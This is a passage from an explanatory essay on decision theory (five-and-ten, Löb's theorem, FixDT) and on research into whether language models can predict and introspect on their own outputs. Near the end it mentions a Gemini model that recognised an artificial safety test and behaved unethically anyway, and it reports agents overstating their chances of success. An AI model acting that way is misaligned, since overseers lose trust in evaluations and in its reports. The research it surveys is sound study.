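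Arntzenius thinks it would be unfortunate for an ideally rational person to end up in the worse equilibrium, so he adds the requirement that her equilibrium have at least as much utility as any other.

In another of Gallow's examples, Nora can take the left box or the right box. If a perfect predictor foresaw that she would take the left one, he put $100 in both, and otherwise he put $10 in both. The boxes always contain the same amount, so causal decision theory gives her no reason to prefer either, and every credence about which she will take is an equilibrium. But her expected winnings are highest if she is certain that she will take the left box, so Arntzenius's addition requires her to be certain of it, which a causal decision theorist should find uncomfortable.

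Evidential decision theory also favours the left box. The causal theorist David Lewis called this kind of choice "managing the news", since Nora gives herself evidence that the boxes are full without helping to fill them. Gallow points out that she would pay up to $90 for the left box, while a friend who could see inside both would think she was wasting the money. Arntzenius designed his theory to be causal, but he brings back the evidential way of deciding when he chooses among equilibria by their utility.

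### The five-and-ten problem

Nora's credence about her act kept changing how the options looked. Worse, an agent that knows its act can stay with a bad choice permanently. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a program that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. They use it to show how hard it can be for an agent to work out what would follow from an act it isn't going to take.

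If the program is certain that it will take the $5, the usual formula for conditional probability leaves the value of taking the $10 undefined, because it divides by the probability of taking the $10, which is 0. Working with proofs instead of probabilities doesn't help, because in logic an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. A program that can prove it will take the $5 can therefore also prove that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, and that if it takes the $10, it gets a million dollars.

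Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and receives the one it takes. The program has its own code and the code of its small world. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the program searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though it seems there shouldn't be a proof that the smaller bill is better.

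Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument has five steps.

1. Suppose P has a proof. The program will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the program gets $5. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The program's proof system can establish this, because it can reason about the program's code.
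4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
5. The program therefore finds a proof and takes the $5.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P", it can prove P itself. The proof of Löb's theorem uses the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence K that is provably equivalent to "if K has a proof, then P". Suppose K has a proof. Then the system can prove both K and that K has a proof, so it can prove P. By assumption, if P has a proof, then P. So if K has a proof, then P, which is equivalent to K. This proves K, and since K now has a proof, P follows.

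This reasoning contains no mistake. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof, because the program rejects the $10 based on a statement that is true only because the program rejects the $10. Reasoning for longer won't help, and the program never observes what it would have gained by taking the $10.

### Attempts to repair it

The program took the $10 only by default. We could instead have it search for any proof about what it would get for taking each bill, starting with the shortest, and act on the first it finds. It would then take the $10, because there is a very short proof that it would get each bill's face value. But spurious proofs can also be short. If we rewrite the world's code so that it behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the proof of the face values gets longer while the spurious proof hardly does, and the program may find the spurious one first.

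A common suggestion is that no real agent can be certain of its acts, since its hardware might fail. This removes the division by zero, but the resulting probabilities can be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. It therefore expects the right path to be terrible and keeps going left, without having learned anything about either path.

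A better method is to make the agent take every act occasionally, so that it can learn from experience what each one does. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to experiment, or it could treat those occasions as exceptions and learn nothing general from them. One way to prevent this is to make the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of its next act.

Even then, an unexpected act can have different results from the same act done habitually. Suppose a program that experiments in this way applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft may go unforeseen or unpunished, but the interviewer would never hire a program that regularly chose to steal. The program's experiments would therefore make stealing look much better than it is.

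People seem to have no such trouble. Gallow imagines that an oracle tells you that you will take $1 when you could take $100. He says you should take the $100, since the prediction doesn't change what you would get from either choice. If you take the $1, you may well have known that you would, but taking it wasn't inevitable. If you had taken the $100, you wouldn't have known that you would take the $1.

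This is good advice for someone who already knows what would happen if she chose differently, but the program has to work that out from its proofs. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the answer looks obvious to us because we have described the world separately from the agent, so we can imagine different agents in it. The agent can't see its world that way from inside. A woman who knows she will take the $10 may also have strange thoughts about the alternative, such as that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still takes the $10. They conclude that nobody yet understands how people get this right.

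### Choosing what to believe

When an oracle picks one of several self-fulfilling answers, as in Heitzig's example of the founder, it decides what will happen. In FixDT (fixed-point decision theory), the agent makes this choice itself. Demski describes the theory in *FixDT*, and Garrabrant supplied the name and many of the ideas.

He starts with the magical railway platform in the Harry Potter books, which people can reach only if they believe they can walk through the wall in front of it. Someone who wants to catch the train should believe she can. An ordinary Bayesian can't follow this advice, because she begins with some probability of getting through and can't choose a different one.

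A FixDT agent instead begins with a map from each set of probabilities it might settle on to the probabilities that events would then have. The map is an influence function that covers everything the agent has beliefs about, but it represents the agent's own opinion of its influence, which may be wrong. The epistemic constraint is that the probabilities the agent settles on must be a fixed point of its map. The instrumental constraint is that they must have the highest expected utility of any fixed point.

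At the platform, 0 and 1 are both fixed points, and the traveller prefers to get through, so under FixDT she should be certain that she will. Konek and Levinstein allowed Bob any credence about his leap across the chasm, but under FixDT he must be certain of success unless he would prefer to fall. In ordinary cases, the agent's beliefs don't influence the outcome, so the map is constant and a FixDT agent believes what a Bayesian would.

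Demski suggests requiring the map to be continuous, so that Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. The sentence L is true if and only if its probability is below one half, so under this requirement an agent can represent L only by a map that falls steeply from 1 to 0 near one half. Demski regards this as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge.

The agent can treat several of these maps as hypotheses and take their weighted average. Like the traders in a logical inductor, each hypothesis pushes the probabilities in some direction and can gain or lose weight. A hypothesis can also be very incomplete. Suppose one contains only the information that rain is 70% likely, and another only that the match will go ahead if and only if it stays dry. Each changes the probabilities just enough to fit its information. Probabilities that satisfy both put rain at 70% and the match at 30%. Neither hypothesis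 changes them, so they are a fixed point of the average whatever the weights.

So far the agent only chooses beliefs. To make it act, Demski proposes connecting its motors directly to its probabilities, so that a robot's arm moves if the robot is confident enough that the arm will move. Demski describes his own typing the same way, writing that his fingers type what he expects them to type. The robot then needs no separate list of possible acts, because its acts are just the events that respond to its beliefs, and it decides what to do by deciding what to expect.

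FixDT does not settle the dispute between causal and evidential theorists about the two boxes, because Demski allows Nora's map to be read in either of two ways. If the map records what usually happens to people who are certain of taking the left box, she should be certain of taking it too, because their boxes contain $100. If the map records only what her certainty causes, her certainty makes no difference to what is in the boxes.

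### Why such an agent may not learn what it controls

An agent without a list of acts has to discover which events respond to its beliefs. Demski doubts that a FixDT agent can do this in general, and he gives reasons but no proof. The agent can't try out different probabilities and record the results, because it observes only whether the event happened, never the probability that its belief produced.

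Suppose a robot's motor turns on with exactly the probability p that the robot gives to its turning on. The function from the robot's probability to the true one is f(p) = p, so every probability is a fixed point. The robot wants the motor on, so it should choose 1. But suppose it gives 10% weight to the false hypothesis that the motor turns on half as often as the robot expects. The weighted average of the two functions is 0.9p + 0.1(p/2) = 0.95p, and its only fixed point is 0. The robot therefore expects the motor to stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses give the motor probability 0 of turning on when p = 0, so the false one loses no weight and the robot never learns that it could have turned the motor on.

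In general, a hypothesis gains credit by moving the agent's probability towards what then happens. The true map never moves the agent away from one of the map's fixed points, so it gains no credit there. A false hypothesis can remove a good fixed point and leave a bad one, and it will never lose credit for this if it agrees with the true map about the bad one.

Demski compares this with a weakness of futarchy, a proposal to choose policies using betting markets. A rich trader can bet so heavily on a policy turning out badly that nobody adopts it. The market then cancels all bets on that policy's results and returns her money, so she has stopped the policy at no cost and without her prediction being tested. Demski thinks the best remedy may be a kind of decision market devised by Caspar Oesterheld, but he has no proposal for combining it with FixDT.

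The outlook is better for fixed points that attract nearby probabilities. A reader's review published with *FixDT* gives an example of a motor that exaggerates the robot's expectations:

f(p) = ½ + ½∛(2p − 1).

At a credence of p = 0.6, the motor turns on with a probability of about 0.79. The fixed points are 0, ½ and 1, and only ½ repels. Suppose the robot gives a weight of 20% to the false hypothesis that the motor turns on with probability p/2, and the rest to the true map. The best fixed point of the weighted average is then about 0.83. At that credence the motor turns on about 94% of the time, as the true map predicts, whereas the false hypothesis predicts 42%. The false hypothesis therefore loses weight, and the robot's best fixed point moves towards 1.

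But the false hypothesis must not start with too much weight. In this example, if its weight is more than 40%, the average has no fixed point except 0, so the motor stays off and the robot learns nothing, just as before. An agent can therefore learn even an attracting fixed point only if it hasn't already come close to ruling it out.

Demski worries that the attracting fixed points may be the bad ones. The reviewer doesn't see what is so bad about giving up the repelling ones, and sketches how a robot might then learn which of two switches it controls when the other behaves like a fair coin. If the first switch's history fits the robot's intentions and the second's looks random, the robot gives more weight to the hypothesis that it controls the first. The reviewer also notes that Demski hasn't worked out how FixDT applies to a series of decisions, which is needed to prove a result of this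 kind.

### Predictions biased towards success

FixDT resembles active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In that theory too, an organism moves by predicting that it will move, and its muscles make the prediction true. But the organism's predictions are biased towards success from the start, whereas a FixDT agent's probabilities have to be accurate. Demski considers whether some of this bias would help a FixDT agent to learn.

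The push towards better acts could come from the robot's motors. If a motor copies the robot's probability for an act, every probability is a fixed point and none of them attracts. If the motor first shifts the probability towards whatever would be best for the robot, only the best acts remain fixed points, and they attract. Demski calls such motors friendly actuators. He objects that they have to compute what would be best. The more they shift the probabilities, the more they determine the decision, until the motor contains an ordinary decision theory.

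The bias could also be applied to the probabilities themselves. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs and knows that its forecasts affect them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it predicted, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and runs become more and more common. The executives tell them to report 10% less than they believe. This might work for a while, but the published figures would no longer match anyone's actual probabilities, and viewers who noticed could add the 10% back.

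Whether viewers add it back depends on whether they respond to the printed figure or to what they think the reporters believe. The same question arises for anyone who hopes to succeed by being overconfident. Confidence expressed in public may win over investors who take it at face value, but it won't sway those who know how much to discount it.

### Steam

Demski has also proposed informally, in an idea that grew out of conversations with Sahil Kulshrestha, that a plan can gain or lose "steam". In the simplest version, a plan's steam is the agent's credence that it will carry the plan out. Every time Nora resists a biscuit, she gets evidence that she is someone who resists biscuits, and her diet gains steam. In another version, steam is the effort or attention that moves such credences. He has since come to think of steam mainly as the agent's probabilities for its future acts, and expects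 many of these probabilities to work as they do in FixDT.

He hopes the idea will help with several problems about self-prediction. One is a paradox of procrastination, in which an agent that is sure it will do something eventually can always put it off until tomorrow, and so never does it. If an agent has limited steam to divide among its plans, it can't rely on all of them getting done later. He also wonders whether the five-and-ten problem arises because taking the $10 has too little steam. These ideas do not yet form a theory from which anyone could prove results.

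Demski's best example is an agent that is good at puzzles but doesn't think so. It avoids puzzles, gives up on them early because it doesn't expect more effort to help, and makes plans that assume it will fail. Demski says such an agent really is bad at puzzles for most purposes. Its low opinion of itself is a fixed point because acting on that opinion produces a record that confirms it. The agent would have to work on a puzzle for longer than it thinks worthwhile to discover that a higher opinion would also be accurate.

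## How well language models predict their own outputs

Nobody can rerun Nora's decision about the cinema, and she remembers her prediction while she makes it. Researchers can avoid both problems with a language model. This is a program that reads a text and repeatedly gives each possible next word or piece of a word a probability, picks one and adds it to the text. Researchers can ask a model how it would answer a question, then ask the question itself in a fresh run that has no record of the prediction, and compare the prediction with the answer.

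Researchers have studied three tasks. In the first, a model predicts whether its answer will be correct, which depends on the facts as well as on the model. In the second, it predicts what its answer will be, whether right or wrong. In the third, it reports an internal state, such as the probability it assigns to a sentence.

A model can predict its own outputs correctly without using information about its internal states. For example, it may predict that it will get a long multiplication wrong because its training data included text about language models and arithmetic. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes as a way of knowing one's own states that differs from how others know them. The usual test is cross-prediction, in which a second model is given the same examples of the first model's behaviour as the first model. If the second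 model predicts the first as well as the first predicts itself, the test gives no evidence of privileged access.

### Predicting the answer

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models, before they answered a question, how likely they were to know the answer. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) extended this to the content of the answer by asking models to predict one of its properties, such as its second letter or whether it would be an even number. They asked for a property because a model asked to predict the whole answer could simply give it. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

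Binder and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) language models on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. Before this training, the models predicted their own outputs about as well as someone who always guesses the most common result. On sets of questions left out of the training, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time after training on Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

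In another experiment, Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions change when its behaviour does. They took the GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no predictions included. Its predictions shifted with the behaviour, though many were still wrong. On questions where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time.

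Binder and colleagues suggest that the model begins to compute its answer internally and works out the property from the result. The model would then have access to the process that produces its output, because it would be running part of that process. This would also explain why the models failed when the answer was long, since a model that has to reply at once can simulate very little of a long answer. They couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether a film review they would write would be favourable.

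### Self-knowledge or resemblance

A model may predict its own outputs well only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random initialization. They measured which of two nearly identical sentences a model assigned the higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. If models can consult their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model.

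Song and colleagues found that the more alike two language models were, the better one model's judgements matched the other's probabilities. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. The models answered the grammar questions well, so they had understood them, but they seem to have used general knowledge of English. However, Song and colleagues hadn't trained the models to predict themselves, and Binder's models also did this poorly before training.

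Training produces a similar result when the task is to describe a model's internal features, which are patterns in its internal numbers that become active for certain inputs, such as the names of cities. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fed features of Llama 3.1 8B directly into several models and trained each to describe what activates them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on new features, against 70.3 for Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from another family. But an earlier Llama scored 77.0, and a version of Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. The advantage over Qwen3-8B comes from representing things in the same way as the model being described, which its close relatives also do.

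*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models without fine-tuning them. One task was to predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the model's own reply. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, was right 60.4% of the time, and the worst 38.2%. Across the paper's four tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). But the other models hadn't learned from the behaviour of the model they were predicting. If every model bases its predictions on how it would answer itself, each will be most accurate about itself, even without any special ability to look inward.

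Naphade and colleagues also used a task that was harder to do by starting the answer. They let models reason at length about a moral dilemma, and in separate runs asked them to predict, without reasoning, what they would decide. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned decisions than were its immediate answers to the same dilemmas. The model may have foreseen where its reasoning would lead. Alternatively, the request for a prediction may have made it consider the dilemma more broadly, which would improve its answer without any knowledge of itself. In Qwen3-32B, the researchers found that the request did spread the model's attention over more of the text.

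*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey, accepts earlier findings that models predict their own outputs better than other models do. It attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned. It argues that the better predictions don't show that a model is explicitly aware of how it processes a question. Similarly, a woman who predicts her reaction to a joke by imagining hearing it uses her sense of humour, but she may have no idea how it works.

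### Predicting what would change the answer

A more useful kind of self-prediction concerns what caused an answer. If a model answers B to a question that includes the hint "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", researchers can ask it whether it would have answered B without the hint, then remove the hint to check. Binder and colleagues found no privileged access for such predictions. Llama predicted whether such pressure would sway it with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted this with 76.5%.

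Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied a much wider range of causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, it made this mistake in 1 of 30. An automated investigator collected thousands of such cases, and the researchers trained models to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Training improved the models' accuracy considerably, bringing it close to that of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the conversation.

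Karvonen and colleagues then ran the cross-prediction test. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on 23,944 claims about themselves and, in a separate training run, on the same number about the other model. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. The models had therefore learned general knowledge about how the target behaves. Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues found a self-prediction advantage with the same two models when the only question was whether a hint had mattered, and suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that with such varied material a model must learn its general habits before any inside information can help.

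Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of access in *Introspective Coupling*. They recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a hint or other cue, and trained the model to report these effects. Such training also changes a model's ordinary answers, so they penalised departures from its original behaviour. Its answers still drifted somewhat, so in some cases a report that was true of the original model was false of the trained one.

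The trained model's reports followed its current behaviour in 79% of the cases involving hints, 82% of those involving moral judgements and 63% of those involving refusals, although nobody had trained it on reports about that behaviour. A model that had only memorised its training examples should have described the original model in these cases, so the results show that the trained model tracks its own behaviour, at least when the changes are small.

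Guo and colleagues also copied the model's internal activity on one question into its processing of another, and measured the effect on the answer and the report. Copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the report too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answer and the report depend on much of the same internal processing. Some correlation would be expected anyway, because the request for a report contains the original question.

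A model's explanations can also help others predict its judgements. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted each model's judgement of a similar case, with and without the explanation. They made 11% to 37% fewer errors with it.

A model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as a sign of privileged access, but the other models hadn't trained on that model's behaviour, so resemblance could again explain the advantage. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it avoids taking active measures,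 but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

### Predicting success

*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim research report, uses models' choices rather than numerical estimates to test whether they can judge which questions are hard for them. In its Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. A model with this ability should delegate the questions it would get wrong. The correlation between a model's choices and the correctness of its earlier answers was at most 0.32, where 1 would be perfect.

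The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for some visible signs of difficulty, so the models may have been using an internal signal of confidence. Other visible signs could still explain it, and the researchers didn't test whether a second model could predict the same results. Kadavath and colleagues had compared self-prediction with prediction by another model, using models of about GPT-3's ability. Binder and colleagues describe those results as mixed but generally favouring self-prediction.

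Success is harder to judge on longer tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to agents, which are models that can read files, run commands and work through many steps. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code.

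| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

An overconfident estimator could still be useful if it gave higher estimates to the tasks that succeed. One measure of this is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Before the work began, this was 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. After the estimators saw the finished code, it was 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. The differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks, but it is clear that seeing the code didn't help much. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible code made the estimators more confident. In one case, the estimate rose from 45% to 82% after the estimator saw the code, which then failed.

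The estimators' confidence fell as the work progressed, whether or not the task was going well. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and the drop was slightly larger on tasks that succeeded.

Asking the estimators to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence, but GPT lowered its estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount. A simple statistical correction, fitted to past estimates and results, improved GPT's calibration more, much as Roush's eyewitness corrected her confidence using her record. Neither method made GPT better at telling successes from failures.

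These estimates came from a separate run that saw only the task, the files and what the other agent had done. They show that a model could infer little from the outside about an agent like itself, but they can't show whether an agent has access to the process that does its own work. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) used confidence that agents stated during their own customer-service tasks. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 scored between 0.52 and 0.69 by the same measure.

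### Reporting an internal state

Some self-reports look like introspection but depend only on visible text. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low, and other models judged the same sentences. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that the models that wrote the sentences had no advantage over the others, because any reader can see that a sentence is erratic. The test is demanding, though, because temperature acts on the probabilities after the model has computed them, so the model could hardly detect it except through the resulting words.

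Lindsey used a more direct method, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls concept injection. The experimenter finds the internal activity associated with a concept, adds it while the model processes unrelated text, and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. Since the concept isn't in the text, a model that names it correctly can't have read it there. Because the experimenter controls the internal state, the experiment can show that the state causes the report.

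In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) dispute what success at such tasks means. They found that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from manipulation of the text they were reading. In their view, the models detect that something is odd but not where it comes from. A model's report that something is odd still depends on an internal state, but the model can make it without knowing that the state is internal.

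Singh and colleagues also examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the text predicted the labels as well as the models did, so general knowledge of the texts was enough to reach that accuracy.

Training may make a model's reports about its internal states depend more on those states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report low-level internal signals, and found that the parts of the model that detect anomalies also help to report signals the model has produced itself. This is evidence that a trained model's internal states can affect its reports about them. No other model was trained to make the same reports, so the study doesn't show whether the trained model has privileged access to its own states. *Understanding AI from the Inside*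 (2026), a survey, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### When the model can read its own prediction

Binder and colleagues asked for the prediction and the answer in separate runs, so the prediction couldn't affect the answer. In a single conversation, the prediction becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it may change the probability of each answer. If the model tends to stay consistent with its earlier output, a prediction that would otherwise have been wrong could turn out right. High accuracy in such a test would therefore be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

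A programming agent that reads its own estimate of a 20% chance of success may give up sooner and confirm the estimate, like Demski's agent that was good at puzzles but expected to fail. Kaddour and colleagues avoided this by using a separate estimator. A company that lets its agents see their own estimates would need to measure the effect before relying on the estimates. Mayne and colleagues varied whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first, because an explanation that comes first can shape the answer.

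The Second Chance Game, from the same report as the Delegate Game, tests whether a model can work out what it would have answered and then avoid that answer. The researchers told the model that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording is different, so the researchers compared the results with a version that described the earlier answer as "lost in transmission".

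Several models changed their answers more often in a game where they were told they had been wrong. The researchers could see the probabilities of four models. When these four changed their answers, they moved to the option they had originally ranked second between 44% and 73% of the time. This could mean that they identified their first choice and rejected it. But two of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, also spread their probabilities more widely in the game, and a model can avoid its old answer fairly often just by answering more randomly. According to the report, answering more randomly could plausibly substitute for self-prediction, so the game is weak evidence that models can predict their own answers.

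### Whether language models act by predicting themselves

In all these experiments, something other than the model's prediction causes the behaviour it predicts. A 2026 proposal is that language models instead act by predicting themselves. A model learns to predict text, and further training and tools let its words affect the world. To deal with people who have expectations about it, the model needs some picture of itself. On this view, its outputs are predictions of what such a system would do in its situation, and they come true because the model produces them.

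On this view, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the system holds it. For example, "I will pick up the glass" is an action if believing it moves the arm. A goal is an outcome that the system expects and that depends on its actions, such as no longer being thirsty. The view is close to FixDT and active inference. It does not easily explain distant goals, since a child who sets out to win an Olympic medal may not expect to win one.

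The proposal's main example is a Gemini model that sometimes recognised a scenario as an artificial safety test and behaved unethically anyway. On this account, the model was continuing the story in the way that seemed most coherent. But the model may have treated the test as a game in which nobody could be hurt, and a system with ordinary goals could do that too.

One version of the proposal is true by construction. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the next word being "yes". At the standard temperature of 1, the program that samples the model's output picks "yes" with probability p, so f(p) = p and every value of p is a fixed point. The model's probabilities are therefore accurate predictions of its next word whatever they are, and accuracy can't explain why it produces one word rather than another. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most probable word. If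 the model gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4, the program always picks "yes", so 0.6 is no longer an accurate prediction. Neither fact shows whether the model represents itself.

One hypothesis is that a model represents what it will do, and that this representation causes its behaviour. Most experiments have instead tested whether changing a model's behaviour changes its predictions. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies with certain words, and it became better at predicting its first word. To test the hypothesis, researchers could train one copy of a model only on statements about what it would do in some situation, and a second copy on the same statements about a different model. They would then put both copies in that situation. If only the first copy's behaviour changed to fit the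 statements, that would support the hypothesis.

When Guo and colleagues trained a model on reports about itself without penalizing changes in its behaviour, the behaviour drifted, and the reports ended up fitting the original model better than the current one. If a model's stated predictions controlled what it did, training it on those statements should have kept its behaviour close to them.

A defender could reply that a model's report about a hypothetical case needn't be the prediction that drives its next word. To test for that internal prediction, researchers would need to find where the model represents what it is about to do, change that representation without changing how the model processes the question, and see whether the answer changes. The copying experiment by Guo and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it altered the processing of the question, which affects both the answer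 and the report.
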